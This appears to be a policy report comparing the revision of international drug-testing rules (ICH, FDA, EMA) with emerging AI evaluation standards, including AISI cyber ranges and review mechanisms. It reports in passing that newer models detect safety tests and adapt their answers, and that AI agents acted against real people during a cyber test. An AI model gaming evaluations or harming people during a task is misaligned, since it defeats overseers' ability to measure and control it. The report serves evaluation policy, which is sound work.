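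The closest thing to data on real programmes is a survey of companies by the Biotechnology Innovation Organization, a US industry association. It collected 22 cases in which NAMs had replaced large-animal studies for biological drugs, according to Pro Anima's *Political agreement on new EU pharmaceutical legislation, Interlaboratory validation of NAM* (2025). The cases show that companies can sometimes leave out such studies, but not how often, because the association was looking for examples. The survey appeared within weeks of the antibody draft, so the draft can't have caused the filings.

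Data are lacking partly because drug development is slow. According to the FDA, an antibody takes up to nine years to develop, so a company that changed its plans in early 2026 may not yet have reached the point where it would have started the six-month study. It is therefore too early to say that companies have ignored the new policy.

### What Europe, Japan and China have done

The European Commission adopted its own roadmap on 1 June 2026. The roadmap covers 15 fields, from pesticides to medicines (Eglovitch, 2026, *EU publishes roadmap to reduce reliance on animal testing*). For medicines, it suggests reducing or waiving repeated-dose studies for advanced cancers and other very severe diseases. It also suggests using records of untreated animals from past studies in place of some new control animals. The Commission plans a conference by 2029 to assess progress.

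The EMA is moving in the same direction as the FDA, but more slowly. EMA's *Consolidated 3-year rolling work plan for the Non-clinical domain* (2025) covers 2026 to 2028. The agency intended to finish its paper on alternatives to monkeys in 2026. The draft of that paper already lists waiving six-month antibody studies as an option. The agency also planned to start collecting data on the difficulties companies have in applying S6(R1). The plan mentions a shortage of monkeys as well as animal welfare, which gives European regulators a practical reason to act. The EMA has since opened a pilot for companies to share NAM data voluntarily, according to RAPS's *EMA launches data sharing pilot to gain confidence in NAMs*.

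Britain has gone further in what it says it will consider. The MHRA, the British regulator, is open to companies departing from ICH's animal studies if they can show that doing so seems to pose no risk to health. By the end of 2026 it also intends to offer companies an early, non-binding opinion on the nonclinical part of an application for a drug developed without animal tests. It still expects animal tests, in line with international guidelines, for drugs that act in a new way, according to Manufacturing Chemist's *MHRA gives guidance to phase out animal testing*. The policy is therefore most useful for drugs whose effects are already well known.

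Japan's drug review agency has suggested that three months of dosing can be enough for antibodies. Japanese companies seem less ready to use NAMs. The industry association surveyed its members in July 2025, three months after the FDA's roadmap, and found strong interest but little experience, especially with using NAMs in applications to regulators. It concluded that companies needed internationally harmonised guidelines and a Japanese system for approving new methods. Nothing in Pro Anima's summary suggests that the FDA's roadmap alone was enough for them.

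China's drug evaluation centre announced a five-year pilot called PIONEER on 7 July 2026 and asked for comments on its rules. Drug companies and makers of NAMs can apply to work with the centre on using these methods in safety testing. The pilot gives companies a formal way to raise the subject in a very large market, but it does not commit China to accepting applications without the usual animal studies. If China waits for the pilot's results before changing its requirements, companies may have to keep doing those studies until about 2031.

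In October 2026 ICMRA, the coalition of drug regulators, called on companies and authorities to adopt alternatives to animal tests wherever and as soon as possible. It also urged caution and described ending all use of animals in general toxicity studies as a long-term goal. Its members agreed on the direction but not on a date or on any particular study to drop.

### Whether ICH will revise S6 or M3

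ICH had not announced a revision of S6 or M3 by mid-2026. The only safety guideline among the projects reported to the Assembly in June was S13, on drugs made from short strands of genetic material (Eglovitch, 2026, *ICH adopts GCP Annex 2, announces progress on other guidelines*). The EMA's plan lists the ICH work that its specialists will support, which includes neither S6 nor M3. Collecting data on S6(R1) could lead to a proposal later, as could the agency's stated aim of identifying new nonclinical topics for ICH.

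M3 matters more for the total number of animals, because it governs chemical drugs. Under the current version, M3(R2), companies are expected to test these drugs in both a rodent and a non-rodent, and to run the full six-month and nine-month studies to support human trials of six months or longer. For biological drugs, M3(R2) covers only the timing of studies, according to an EMA question-and-answer document, so changing its second-species rule would have little effect on antibody testing.

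Specialists have begun to discuss that rule. Cruelty Free International, a campaign group, held a workshop on it in Washington with Johns Hopkins University, which almost 90 people attended. The speakers included staff of the FDA, the EMA, the drug company Merck Healthcare and the NC3Rs, Britain's national centre for reducing animal research. Cruelty Free International's *We co-hosted a workshop exploring opportunities to reduce animal use* reports that participants used the recent change to the rat cancer study as an example of how to re-examine an old requirement. It does not report an agreement to drop the second species.

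Researchers are also collecting the evidence that such a decision would need. According to its *Review of the use of two species in regulatory toxicology studies*, NC3Rs is asking companies for data on drugs tested under M3(R2). It will examine how often the two species show similar effects in short studies, how often new effects appear in long ones, and what risk patients might have faced if companies had used only one species. Earlier data from Prior and colleagues were discouraging. Companies that dropped a species would have missed new toxic effects for more than a third of the chemical drugs that the study's panels thought suitable for this approach.

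The last revision of M3 began in 2006 and took about three years. The next one could take longer if it reopens the second-species rule, because the new data may well support keeping two species for many chemical drugs. A regulator that defended the rule on those grounds would be responding to evidence, so its refusal to drop the rule would not count as lock-in.

### How fast the evidence allows regulators to move

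The FDA argues that animal tests often fail to predict what happens in people. Its main example is TGN1412, an antibody that six healthy volunteers received in a London trial in 2006. Monkeys had tolerated doses up to 500 times the planned human dose. Within minutes, all six volunteers had a massive immune reaction, and several of their organs failed. The antibody's target works differently in monkeys, so the animal study could not reveal the danger.

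The TGN1412 case is good evidence against relying on monkeys alone, but it provides little evidence about how long a monkey study should last. The reaction took minutes, and neither a three-month nor a six-month monkey study would have revealed it. Tests on human cells are not necessarily better. Laboratories have since developed tests on human blood and immune cells that can predict such reactions, but according to the title of the paper that the FDA cites on TGN1412, whole-blood tests predict the reaction to that drug poorly.

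The agency also says that over 90% of drugs that appear safe in animals never win approval. Many of these fail because they don't work, which a safety study is not designed to detect. The figure also leaves out the drugs that companies abandoned because of harm to animals, so it can't show how many dangerous drugs the tests kept from people.

The better argument for the antibody draft is biological. If nearly all the harm comes from an excess of the drug's known effect, it should usually appear within three months of high dosing. Once an animal has developed antibodies against the drug, it can't provide much more information, however long the study runs. Developers also follow patients closely in trials, and often have some human data by the time the six-month monkey study would have finished.

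Toxicologists who want more proof also have a reasonable case. In RAPS's *FDA seeks to reduce animal testing requirements*, a commentator named Vandivort defends their demand that a new method be at least as good as the old one, because people are given the drug after these tests. The FDA says that validated alternatives exist for skin allergy and for impurities that damage DNA, but not for long-term toxicity or harm to unborn children. Moving faster to non-animal methods in those last two areas would mean losing information that nothing can yet replace.

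The antibody draft also doesn't compare results in monkeys at three and six months. ICH had such evidence when it shortened Japan's four-week studies, and it ran a long experiment before relaxing the rat cancer study. A convincing comparison would need many antibodies. If one in 20 caused a serious effect that first appeared after three months, researchers would need results for 59 antibodies to have a 95% chance of including at least one that did. The large agencies probably have enough finished studies on file to attempt this, and publishing the result would help other regulators decide whether to follow.

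On the present evidence, the FDA has good grounds for making three-month animal studies the norm for antibodies against well-understood targets. If no earlier drug has acted on the target, less is known for the weight-of-evidence assessment, and a longer study is easier to defend. The argument does not apply to chemical drugs, which are tested in animals in large part because they can have unexpected effects on other parts of the body.

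### Has the FDA left the common standard?

So far the FDA has made a change on paper that adds to the pressure for a joint revision, but it has not left the common standard in practice. The antibody draft keeps S6(R1) in force and mostly uses the flexibility it already allows. No published data show that companies have stopped running six-month studies because of the draft.

The FDA showed that one regulator can rewrite its advice much faster than ICH can. It went from the roadmap to a detailed draft on antibodies in less than eight months, without needing anyone else's consent, while a large ICH project takes four to six years. But the agency concedes that companies will keep meeting the strictest requirements among their main markets, and its next steps include further work through ICH.

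The three founding regulators might still end the routine six-month study without revising S6(R1), since all of them have now published papers that favour shorter testing of antibodies. Their reviewers would have to accept the same three-month study for the same drug. Some regulators went beyond S6(R1) by asking for a second species in long studies when the guideline normally required only one. How all three agencies treat the first antibodies submitted with only three months of monkey data will therefore be a better test of whether the six-month study has ended in practice than the wording of the final guidance.

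## Where AI evaluation resembles drug testing and where it does not

The FDA can rewrite its own advice on animal tests within months, but companies still have to run the studies that other regulators expect. Common rules for AI evaluation are much newer than ICH's guidelines. Governments began working on them together in November 2024, and so far they have agreed on general advice but not on any test that every developer must run.

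### What governments have agreed so far

The main forum is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. It began as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and was renamed at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, where the UK became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

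*International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists eight points of agreement, most of which describe good scientific practice. Evaluators should decide in advance what they want to find out, check their results for errors, and report their methods in enough detail for others to repeat the work. They should also consider different languages, because a model's safeguards may work less well in some. None of the eight points specifies a test or a pass mark. The members left five questions open, including how to test a complete AI system instead of the model alone, and how flexible a report template should be. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, described the outcome as a "preliminary consensus" and said its AI centre would continue to advocate for US interests in the Network.

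The Network (NAAIMES) finished its first guidance, *Best Practice* (2026), in July 2026. It advises independent evaluators on automated tests, in which software marks a model's answers. It covers how to choose a suitable test and how to bring out a model's best performance, since a badly worded prompt can make a capable model look weak. It leaves out several kinds of test that matter for serious risks: tests of AI agents, attempts to break a model's safeguards, measurements of how a model tends to behave, and studies of how much a model helps users carry out a task. The members plan to work on agents next, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

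Some laws go further than the Network. The EU's AI Act requires developers to evaluate general-purpose models that present systemic risk. The AI Office can demand information, ask for safety measures, remove a model from the market or impose fines, as Paskov, Berglund and colleagues explain in *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (2024). Under the EU's code of practice, evaluations must be sound on their own terms, informative about real conditions and repeatable. These rules govern the quality of a test, so a developer can change the test and still meet them. In the United States, California's SB 53 places obligations on developers of frontier models, the most capable ones, while a federal executive order set up an evaluation process that is officially voluntary. Sixteen companies, including Amazon, Google and Meta, promised in 2024 to set thresholds for intolerable risk and to assess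 whether their models had crossed them.

### Published comparisons with drug regulation

Comparisons between AI and medicines usually focus on the FDA's power to approve drugs. *Certified Safe* (2024) outlines a system in which a company could not market a frontier model until a regulator had approved it on the basis of experiments, as the FDA does for drugs. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) argues that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out, and that the same may be true of AI. In its view, rich technology firms can treat fines as a normal business cost, whereas a drug company that fails to satisfy the regulator cannot sell the drug. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) uses the history of drug and aviation safety to dispute the idea that regulation holds back innovation.

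Opponents accept the comparison but draw the opposite conclusion. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues that delaying one frontier model could slow progress across the whole economy, and that large companies could survive the wait more easily than start-ups or university laboratories.

*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) examines what makes drug approval work and whether AI meets the same conditions. A drug is a single molecule that stays the same after approval, but developers and customers can change an AI model after its release by training it further or building it into other software. This makes it hard to say when the model has become a new product. Drug regulators also know most of what can go wrong and have standard measurements for harms such as liver damage, while AI may cause harms that nobody has thought to test for. Carpenter and Ezell conclude that the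 conditions may not yet exist for AI but could develop, as they did for drugs over most of a century.

They also think harmonisation matters far more for AI than for medicines, because AI risks can spread across borders and developers could move to countries with weaker rules. But they worry that strong uniformity would prevent countries from learning from one another's experiments. They add that looser rules abroad did not lower American drug standards, since Europe moved towards the stricter American approach.

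All these comparisons concern the FDA and its power to approve drugs, not ICH. Applying the causes of lock-in from ICH's history to AI is therefore an inference from the drug cases, with no dedicated literature to support it.

### The strictest market

Drug companies tend to run every test that an important regulator may require, because they want one set of studies for all their markets. AI developers have an even simpler reason to satisfy the strictest regulator, since they usually sell one model everywhere, whereas a drug company can launch in one country while it waits for approval in another. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a release to a limited group of organisations, with access for all paying ChatGPT users to follow within days.

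One government can sometimes make a model unavailable everywhere. In June 2026 the United States used export controls to bar foreign nationals, including those living in America, from using Anthropic's most advanced models. Anthropic found the order so difficult to enforce that it shut the models down completely for several weeks, according to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. The United States had this power partly because Anthropic is an American company. If a small country made an unusual demand, a developer would be more likely to stop offering the model there.

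Unlike drugs, AI models mostly do not need approval before sale. Carpenter and Ezell argue that drug testing rules get much of their force from the regulator's power to refuse a product. An AI developer that replaces an expected test with a better one may have to answer questions or pay a fine, but in most places it can sell the model in the meantime. This makes it easier for AI developers than for drug companies to depart from a common test.

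The Cato Institute argues that the voluntary American process has become licensing in disguise, because companies that stay out of it can expect retaliation. The institute opposes this kind of vetting in general, but the shutdown did happen and it hurt Anthropic. Even if the institute is right, the process is unlikely to lock in a particular test, because companies have no public standard to follow. Their problem is that they can't predict what officials will want.

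Many AI tests are also cheap. Suppose a test costs $10,000 and an objection from any regulator would cost $1 million. By the same arithmetic as for drug companies, skipping the test saves money on average only if there is more than a 99% chance that every regulator will accept its absence. A developer would therefore keep running a cheap test as long as one important regulator might ask for it. This would waste little money, and the developer could still run a better test as well. The danger is that officials might keep being reassured by good results on the old test.

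### Accumulated investment

Animal laboratories, trained pathologists and decades of records on untreated rats make the standard drug studies easier to run than a new method. AI evaluators have invested mainly in software. Programs such as Inspect and Moonshot include many public benchmarks, as NAAIMES notes, and an evaluator in a hurry may well choose from those. But the same program can run a new test about as easily as an old one, while a rat laboratory is of little use for testing human cells on a chip.

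AI tests also become less useful over time, whereas a laboratory's record of tumours in untreated rats becomes more useful with every study, because the rats stay much the same. The questions in an AI test can leak into training data, and a model that has seen them may score higher than it should. Evaluators can keep the questions private, but then outsiders can't easily check the questions' quality. Even a secret test stops separating the best models once they all score near the top. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, 99.9% on the reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test.

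Investment could still build up around testing firms. The Network wants to support a growing number of independent evaluators, who would earn money from tests they already know how to run, much as contract laboratories do from rat studies. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) describes a similar pressure in medical devices, where a manufacturer can hire one auditor to check that it meets several countries' rules. Each country can keep its own standard but has a reason to choose one that the auditors already use.

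NAAIMES identifies a further bias, which is that evaluators who decide to automate may drift towards testing abilities that software can easily mark, even if those are not the ones they care about. For now, accumulated investment is a much weaker cause of lock-in for AI than for drugs.

### Tests without outcome data

Clinical trials show drug regulators how a medicine affects people, so they can check at least some of the earlier tests against the results. ICH could relax its heart-rhythm rules partly because human studies had already provided the necessary data. AI evaluators have nothing comparable for the most serious risks. A test may show that a model can explain how to make a dangerous virus, but nobody can run a trial to learn how often such explanations lead to an outbreak. Carpenter and Ezell consider AI evaluation's lack of large samples and well-defined risks perhaps the greatest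 obstacle to FDA-style approval.

Results can also change for reasons unrelated to how dangerous a model is. Paskov and colleagues cite research in which rephrasing a question substantially changed a model's score, and another case in which scores on the same science test varied across ten runs. They also criticise Meta's safety tests of Llama 3, a model that users can download and modify. Meta checked whether the model would agree to harmful requests, but its tests did not account for users removing the safeguards, which they can do cheaply with further training. The results were therefore poor evidence about the risk after release.

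The nearest parallel among drug tests is the two-year rat study, whose results clinical trials can't check either. Regulators were at least able to test whether they could predict the outcome in rats. AI evaluators could similarly check whether a quick test predicts the result of a longer, more realistic one. That would help them drop redundant tests, but they still would not know how well the realistic test predicts harm.

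Without outcome data, a poor test may stay in use because nobody can prove that it is poor. This could delay a new rule for as long as lock-in would, although it is a different problem. Cybersecurity is a partial exception, because investigators can study real attacks. AISI also plans to track how well AI-assisted searches for security flaws work on real systems.

### Revision by consensus

An ICH guideline changes only when ICH members agree on a new text. The Network's guidance is advice to evaluators, so any national institute can adopt a better test without asking the others. The need for members to agree, which is a cause of lock-in at ICH, is therefore nearly absent from the Network's work so far.

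The resemblance is much stronger in the bodies that write international technical standards. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) reviews its standards every five years, and its electrical counterpart, the IEC, every three to twelve. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025), which reports these intervals, finds that existing risk management standards are thorough but often abstract, and that the standards bodies do not update them fast enough for frontier AI. The slow pace does little harm while a standard requires only that a company analyse its risks, but it would matter far more if a standard named particular tests and a law then required companies to follow it.

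*A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* finds a growing consensus, across countries that regulate AI very differently, that today's evaluations fall short. Agreeing on a replacement is probably harder, as it was with ICH's safety pharmacology guideline.

Report templates may become hard to change before the tests do. Drug regulators took up to 13 years to switch to a new template for side-effect reports, partly because of their existing databases. AI evaluators have few such databases yet and are still deciding what a report should contain. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the Canadian government department ISED, asks for enough detail for readers to understand and trust the results. The paper also asks evaluators to withhold dangerous material, such as test questions about biological weapons, so a common template would have to allow for omissions.

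### What companies know and governments do not

Drug companies strongly influenced ICH's rules because they had the data and paid for much of the research, including the validation of the engineered mice. AI developers probably have an even greater advantage, because a drug company must give the regulator a full file of studies before it can sell anything, while AI developers often keep details of their models secret. Carpenter and Ezell describe the developers' documentation as inconsistent and incomplete. A regulator may see only some of a company's tests, or may see the original model but not a modified version.

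Companies also wrote the first rules. Ziosi and colleagues compared the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with international standards. The frameworks covered specific dangers of frontier models sooner than the standards did, but they often left out why a company had set a threshold where it did, or how a test result translated into the likelihood and severity of harm. If governments base common rules on these frameworks, they may adopt the thresholds without knowing the reasons for them.

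Governments evaluating AI are in one respect better placed than drug regulators, who rely mostly on studies that companies run or pay for. AISI builds and runs its own tests. It has tested OpenAI's models with their cyber safeguards switched off, which gives a better idea of what the models can do than testing the public versions would. But an institute generally needs the developer's help to get such access, and the developer could refuse.

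There are few frontier developers, so governments can meet with all of them together, which should make it easier to change a rule. But each company provides a large share of the evidence, so losing one company's cooperation would be serious. Researchers also have few independent cases to learn from, because one company's models tend to resemble each other.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) expects developers to prefer some harmonisation between the national institutes, as drug companies did. Developers, like drug companies, have more reason to object to a test that raises false alarms than to one their models pass too easily.

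### Conditions of membership

Unlike ICH, the Network appears to have no rules that prospective members must apply before joining. Even at ICH, such conditions did little to spread the safety guidelines. Small regulators seem to have adopted the guidelines mainly so they could rely on other countries' expertise.

AI guidance could spread in the same way. In July 2026 the Australian government put the Network's new guidance on its website (*Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models*, 2026). Australia's AI Safety Institute had helped to write this guidance, whereas Australia had no vote on the ICH guidelines it adopted. Most countries are not members of the Network, and a government with no specialists of its own may copy what the ten members publish. If it also turns the guidance into law, as Egypt did with ICH's quality guidelines, it may find the text harder to change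 than the countries that wrote it do.

### How quickly the tests go out of date

AISI's cyber ranges, simulated computer networks for a model to attack, show how quickly an AI test can stop being useful. The first, The Last Ones, imitates a small, weakly defended company network. An attack takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, in three of ten attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It also solved 73% of a separate set of expert-level hacking tasks; no model could complete any of them before April 2025. A later version completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and also beat AISI's other range, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

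AISI then built harder ranges with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. The hardest, Zero Energy, had stronger security and no planted way in. Experts spent five months building it, according to Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 attempts, the fastest of which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI published the results on 1 December in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). AISI had expected the range to hold "for a lot longer", according to Shanklin (2026) in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

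The conditions favoured the models because their safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a set-up error gave them extra access at the start. The results therefore can't show how the public versions would do against a well-defended company. But AISI had built a much harder test, and it stopped being useful after its first use on these models.

| Change | Time taken |
|---|---|
| ICH relaxes the rule on the two-year rat study, from proposal to final text | 11½ years |
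| ICH revises its stability guideline, from priority to final text | 6 years |
| The Network publishes its first guidance, counted from its founding | 20 months |
| Models go from first beating AISI's small network to beating its hardest | Under 8 months |
| Experts build Zero Energy | 5 months |

A large ICH revision takes four to six years, at least six times as long as models took to advance from AISI's small network to its hardest one. Progress may not continue at that rate, and other kinds of test may stay useful for longer. Still, if governments had started negotiating a common rule around The Last Ones in April 2026, the test would have stopped separating the best models long before the negotiations ended. Rats, by contrast, responded to drugs in 2022 much as they had in 2011, so a late decision about the rat study was about as useful as an early one.

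One institute can move much faster than a group. In August 2026 AISI reported that AI agents had acted against real people during one of its cyber tests. It paused its riskiest evaluations, tightened the agents' internet access, added live monitoring and reconsidered its test design. By 1 October it was ready to resume most of the work, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). AISI did not have to wait for other institutes before making these changes, though they could copy them.

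Evidence about an AI test's difficulty also arrives quickly. ICH had to wait three years for the last results of its rat experiment, while AISI learned within hours that a model could beat Zero Energy. This speed should make it easier to agree that a test has become too easy. The old test would still be useful, for example to show when a cheaper model has caught up with the leading models.

Low scores are harder to interpret. Mythos Preview kept improving as AISI let it generate more text, up to 100 million tokens (words or parts of words), and AISI expected further gains beyond that. A shared rule with a fixed limit could therefore make a model look less dangerous than it would be in the hands of someone willing to spend more. A fixed test can also become less informative because newer models can often detect when they are being tested and may then give the expected answers, according to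 AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026).

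## How common AI rules could be kept open to revision

A common rule on AI evaluation could be out of date before governments finish putting it into effect. Drug regulation suggests several ways to make such rules easier to change, though each has drawbacks. Governments have hardly tried them for AI, so the evidence for them comes mainly from medicines.

### Fix the question and leave the method open

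ICH's safety pharmacology guideline lasted partly because it left the choice of equipment open, and ICH could revise the analysis of heart-rhythm data without changing the 10-millisecond limit. Governments could similarly agree on a question about AI, such as whether a model can break into a company network without human help, and on what a developer must do if it can. They would name the test in a separate document that is easier to change.

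The International Network's guidance, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), already puts the question before the choice of test.

OpenAI has already updated the contents of a test while still measuring the same ability. ExploitBench measures whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% and the older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5%, but both may have learned about old flaws in training. OpenAI therefore built a version from flaws of the previous three months, on which Astra scored 39.0% and Sol 5.5%. Astra's score was about seven times Sol's on the new version, although the two models had looked fairly similar on the original. The new version may also have used stricter scoring, so the drop from 100% to 39% doesn't show how much Astra had memorised.

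The main drawback of leaving the method open is that results become harder to compare, and a developer may pick the method that makes its model look safest. NAAIMES partly addresses this by recommending that evaluators always mark answers in the same way but vary the prompts and settings if they want to find a model's best performance. Regulators also need staff who can judge unfamiliar methods, and small countries often lack them.

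### Harmonise reports before tests

ICH could revise its tests without changing the layout of the drug dossier. Governments could likewise agree on a format for AI evaluation reports while they still disagree about the tests. In each report, evaluators could state which version of the model they tested, whether its safeguards were on, how many attempts the model had and how much text it could generate. According to AISI, the Network's members already agree that evaluators should describe each evaluation separately and that templates help.

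A reporting format with the wrong fields can take years to replace. If a template has no field for the limit on generated text, nobody can later tell whether a low score came from a weak model or a tight limit. Evaluators should therefore record more than they currently need and keep the raw results. They could also borrow from the EU's code of practice, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Under the code, developers give each update of their safety framework a version number, a date and a log of what changed and why.

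### Let the evidence for a replacement build up

After ICH's addendum, running the rat study was still easier than skipping it, and Europe's AI code may have a similar effect. The code says that equal or better safety achieved by other, more efficient means deserves recognition. But interface (2025), a think tank, expects developers that comply by other means to face closer scrutiny, which would make following the code the practical route for most.

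Regulators could reduce this penalty by accepting results from a new test alongside the old one for a fixed period, and by promising not to punish a developer if the new test proves unreliable. But they could not promise to ignore the results, because a regulator has to act if an experimental test shows that a model can help attack a power grid. Some developers will avoid new tests for that reason.

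Running two tests also costs more than running one, though often not much more when the tests are automated. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the median successful run on AISI's hardest network cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Studies with human participants cost much more.

The period of overlap would be more useful if developers and evaluators wrote down their predictions before each test, as companies and regulators did in ICH's rat experiment. If evaluators can predict the result of an expensive test from a cheap one, they can run the expensive one less often. But forecasts can be badly wrong, as AISI's was for its hardest network. The EU's code already requires developers to estimate when they will have a model in a higher risk tier than any of their existing models, and to give their reasons.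 Regulators could compare these estimates with what happens.

ICH struggled to recruit companies because they gained little from taking part, so regulators might make submitting predictions a condition of using the new test. A developer could cheat by running the test privately before making its predictions. To prevent this, a government institute could hold the test and collect the predictions before giving anyone access.

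### Review dates, expiry dates and clarifications

The independent experts who chaired the drafting of the safety chapter of the EU's AI code recommended regular reviews, for example every two years, so that developers know when to expect changes. They recommended emergency updates only in rare cases. According to the law firm BCLP, the AI Office will review the code at least every two years.

Two years between reviews, though short for a standards body, is long for a cybersecurity test. AISI estimates the length of the longest hacking tasks that models can reliably complete, measured in hours of a human expert's time. In February 2026 it estimated that this length was doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At that rate, it would grow about 34-fold in two years. AISI's estimate from three months earlier, a doubling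 every eight months, implies only an eightfold increase. Because the estimates are changing this fast, governments can't be confident of choosing the right review interval in advance.

A test's age is also a poor guide to whether it still works. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026), by Akhtar and colleagues, calls a benchmark saturated when it no longer reliably separates the best models. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reports that 29 of the 60 benchmarks in that study were highly saturated. The rate was 54.5% for benchmarks more than five years old and 42.9% for those less than two years old, a small difference in a sample of this size. It would make more sense to review a test when the leading models' scores are so close that the differences could be chance, and to keep a fixed review date as a backstop.

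An expiry date is a stronger measure than a review, because the old test lapses if governments can't agree on what to do next, whereas after a failed review it stays in force. Anyone who would prefer no test at all then only has to drag out the talks. Expiry dates therefore suit a named test better than the duty to evaluate, and they need a fallback. The AI Act has a possible model for that fallback. Its text, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, lets the European Commission set common rules itself if the AI Office finds a code of practice inadequate.

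Frequently replacing tests uses up expert time. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) describes a cycle in which each new set of hard questions requires experts working near the limit of human ability in their field. Governments that promise a new test every six months may get poor tests.

Between reviews, regulators could issue clarifications, as ICH did with its questions and answers on heart rhythm. A clarification might raise the limit on how much text a model can generate in a test, or replace the old software flaws used in the test with recent ones. Officials could misuse this route to make large changes without consultation, so governments could let clarifications change how evaluators run a test, but not the question it answers or the consequences of the result.

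### Who has to agree

One regulator's permission to skip a test rarely frees a drug company from running it, because other regulators may still require it. Governments could avoid this problem for AI by agreeing in advance what evidence would justify a new test, and by all accepting the new test from the same day. The British and American institutes set a small precedent for joint work in July 2026, when they published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026) used ExploitBench among other tests. The two governments did not promise to accept each other's future results, but shared work gives them a better basis for doing so.

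Secrecy could hinder common AI rules, because a government can hardly accept another country's test if it is not allowed to see it. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* that American agencies had until 1 August 2026 to set up a classified process for benchmarking frontier models.

Joint acceptance also spreads mistakes, as happened with the engineered-mouse tests. If regulators had decided separately, some might have kept the long mouse study in use for longer, which would have produced more data for comparison.

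The same companies funded and ran the checks on those mice, which is a good reason to include independent experts when governments choose AI tests. Including them may not be enough, however. Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 experts on AI standards for *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* One said that large technology companies pay people to work on standards for 80 hours a week, while civil society experts struggle to find five hours. Another thought a newcomer would need more than 18 months to feel comfortable with the process. Independent experts would therefore need pay and training. They would also need some control over which models and tasks are included in a comparison.

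Wider participation can slow the work. Some interviewees complained that irregular attendees reopened questions that others had almost settled. Complete independence is also hard to find in a small field. Akhtar and colleagues, for example, disclose that some contributors to their study had worked on models or evaluations that it analysed.

### Standards bodies and faster institutions

Roberts and Ziosi propose dividing the work between two kinds of organisation. Bodies such as ISO would handle "trailing-edge" matters, on which experts largely agree, such as how a company should manage risk. AI security institutes and industry consortia would write "leading-edge" technical specifications, including particular tests. An ISO standard might describe the steps of an evaluation, while the consortium MLCommons supplies a benchmark for one of them. ISO takes 18 to 36 months to write a standard,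 which is tolerable for a risk management process but far too slow for a cybersecurity test.

Roberts and Ziosi considered two alternatives. The first was to let new organisations replace the old ones, as happened with internet standards. But internet companies needed common standards for their products to work together. AI developers can sell models without a safety standard, so they have less reason to write a good one unprompted. The second was for ISO to use its fast-track procedures more. Roberts and Ziosi think that these procedures would still be too slow and that their lighter scrutiny would make it easier for companies to control the outcome.

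Their research covered fairness in language models, and they do not claim it represents all AI standards. But the argument about speed applies at least as strongly to cybersecurity. Drug regulators already benefit from a similar division, because laboratories can keep following the same OECD rules on record-keeping and inspection when ICH changes a test.

Institutions that can act faster represent fewer people. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) compares three groups of countries that could write standards. It rates a small group of like-minded governments high on speed and expertise but low on legitimacy, and a worldwide group the other way round. These ratings are judgements, but the trade-off is plausible. If a national law refers to an ISO standard that refers to an institute's test, the institute could change companies' legal duties in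 countries that had no say by revising the test. Those countries could insist on approving each update, but this would bring back much of the delay.

### An example: replacing a cybersecurity test

Suppose the EU, Japan and the United Kingdom all require developers to test whether a new model can break into a simulated company network. Each model gets ten attempts, and a model that succeeds at least five times needs strong safeguards before release. This rule and the timetable below are invented, but the results for named models are real.

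**Month 0.** Five new models from three developers each succeed in all ten attempts. A model with a true success rate of 74% would succeed in all ten about one time in 20, so the test can no longer separate a fairly reliable attacker from a perfect one. The governments had agreed that such results would start a review. The five models still need safeguards, because they have shown they can break in. The old test is still useful as a rough filter for weaker models.

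In month 1, the institutes issue a clarification asking evaluators to report how long each successful attack took. GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra were equally reliable on AISI's hardest network, but their median times were 15.4 and 42.6 hours. Timing can therefore show some differences between models while the institutes look for a better test.

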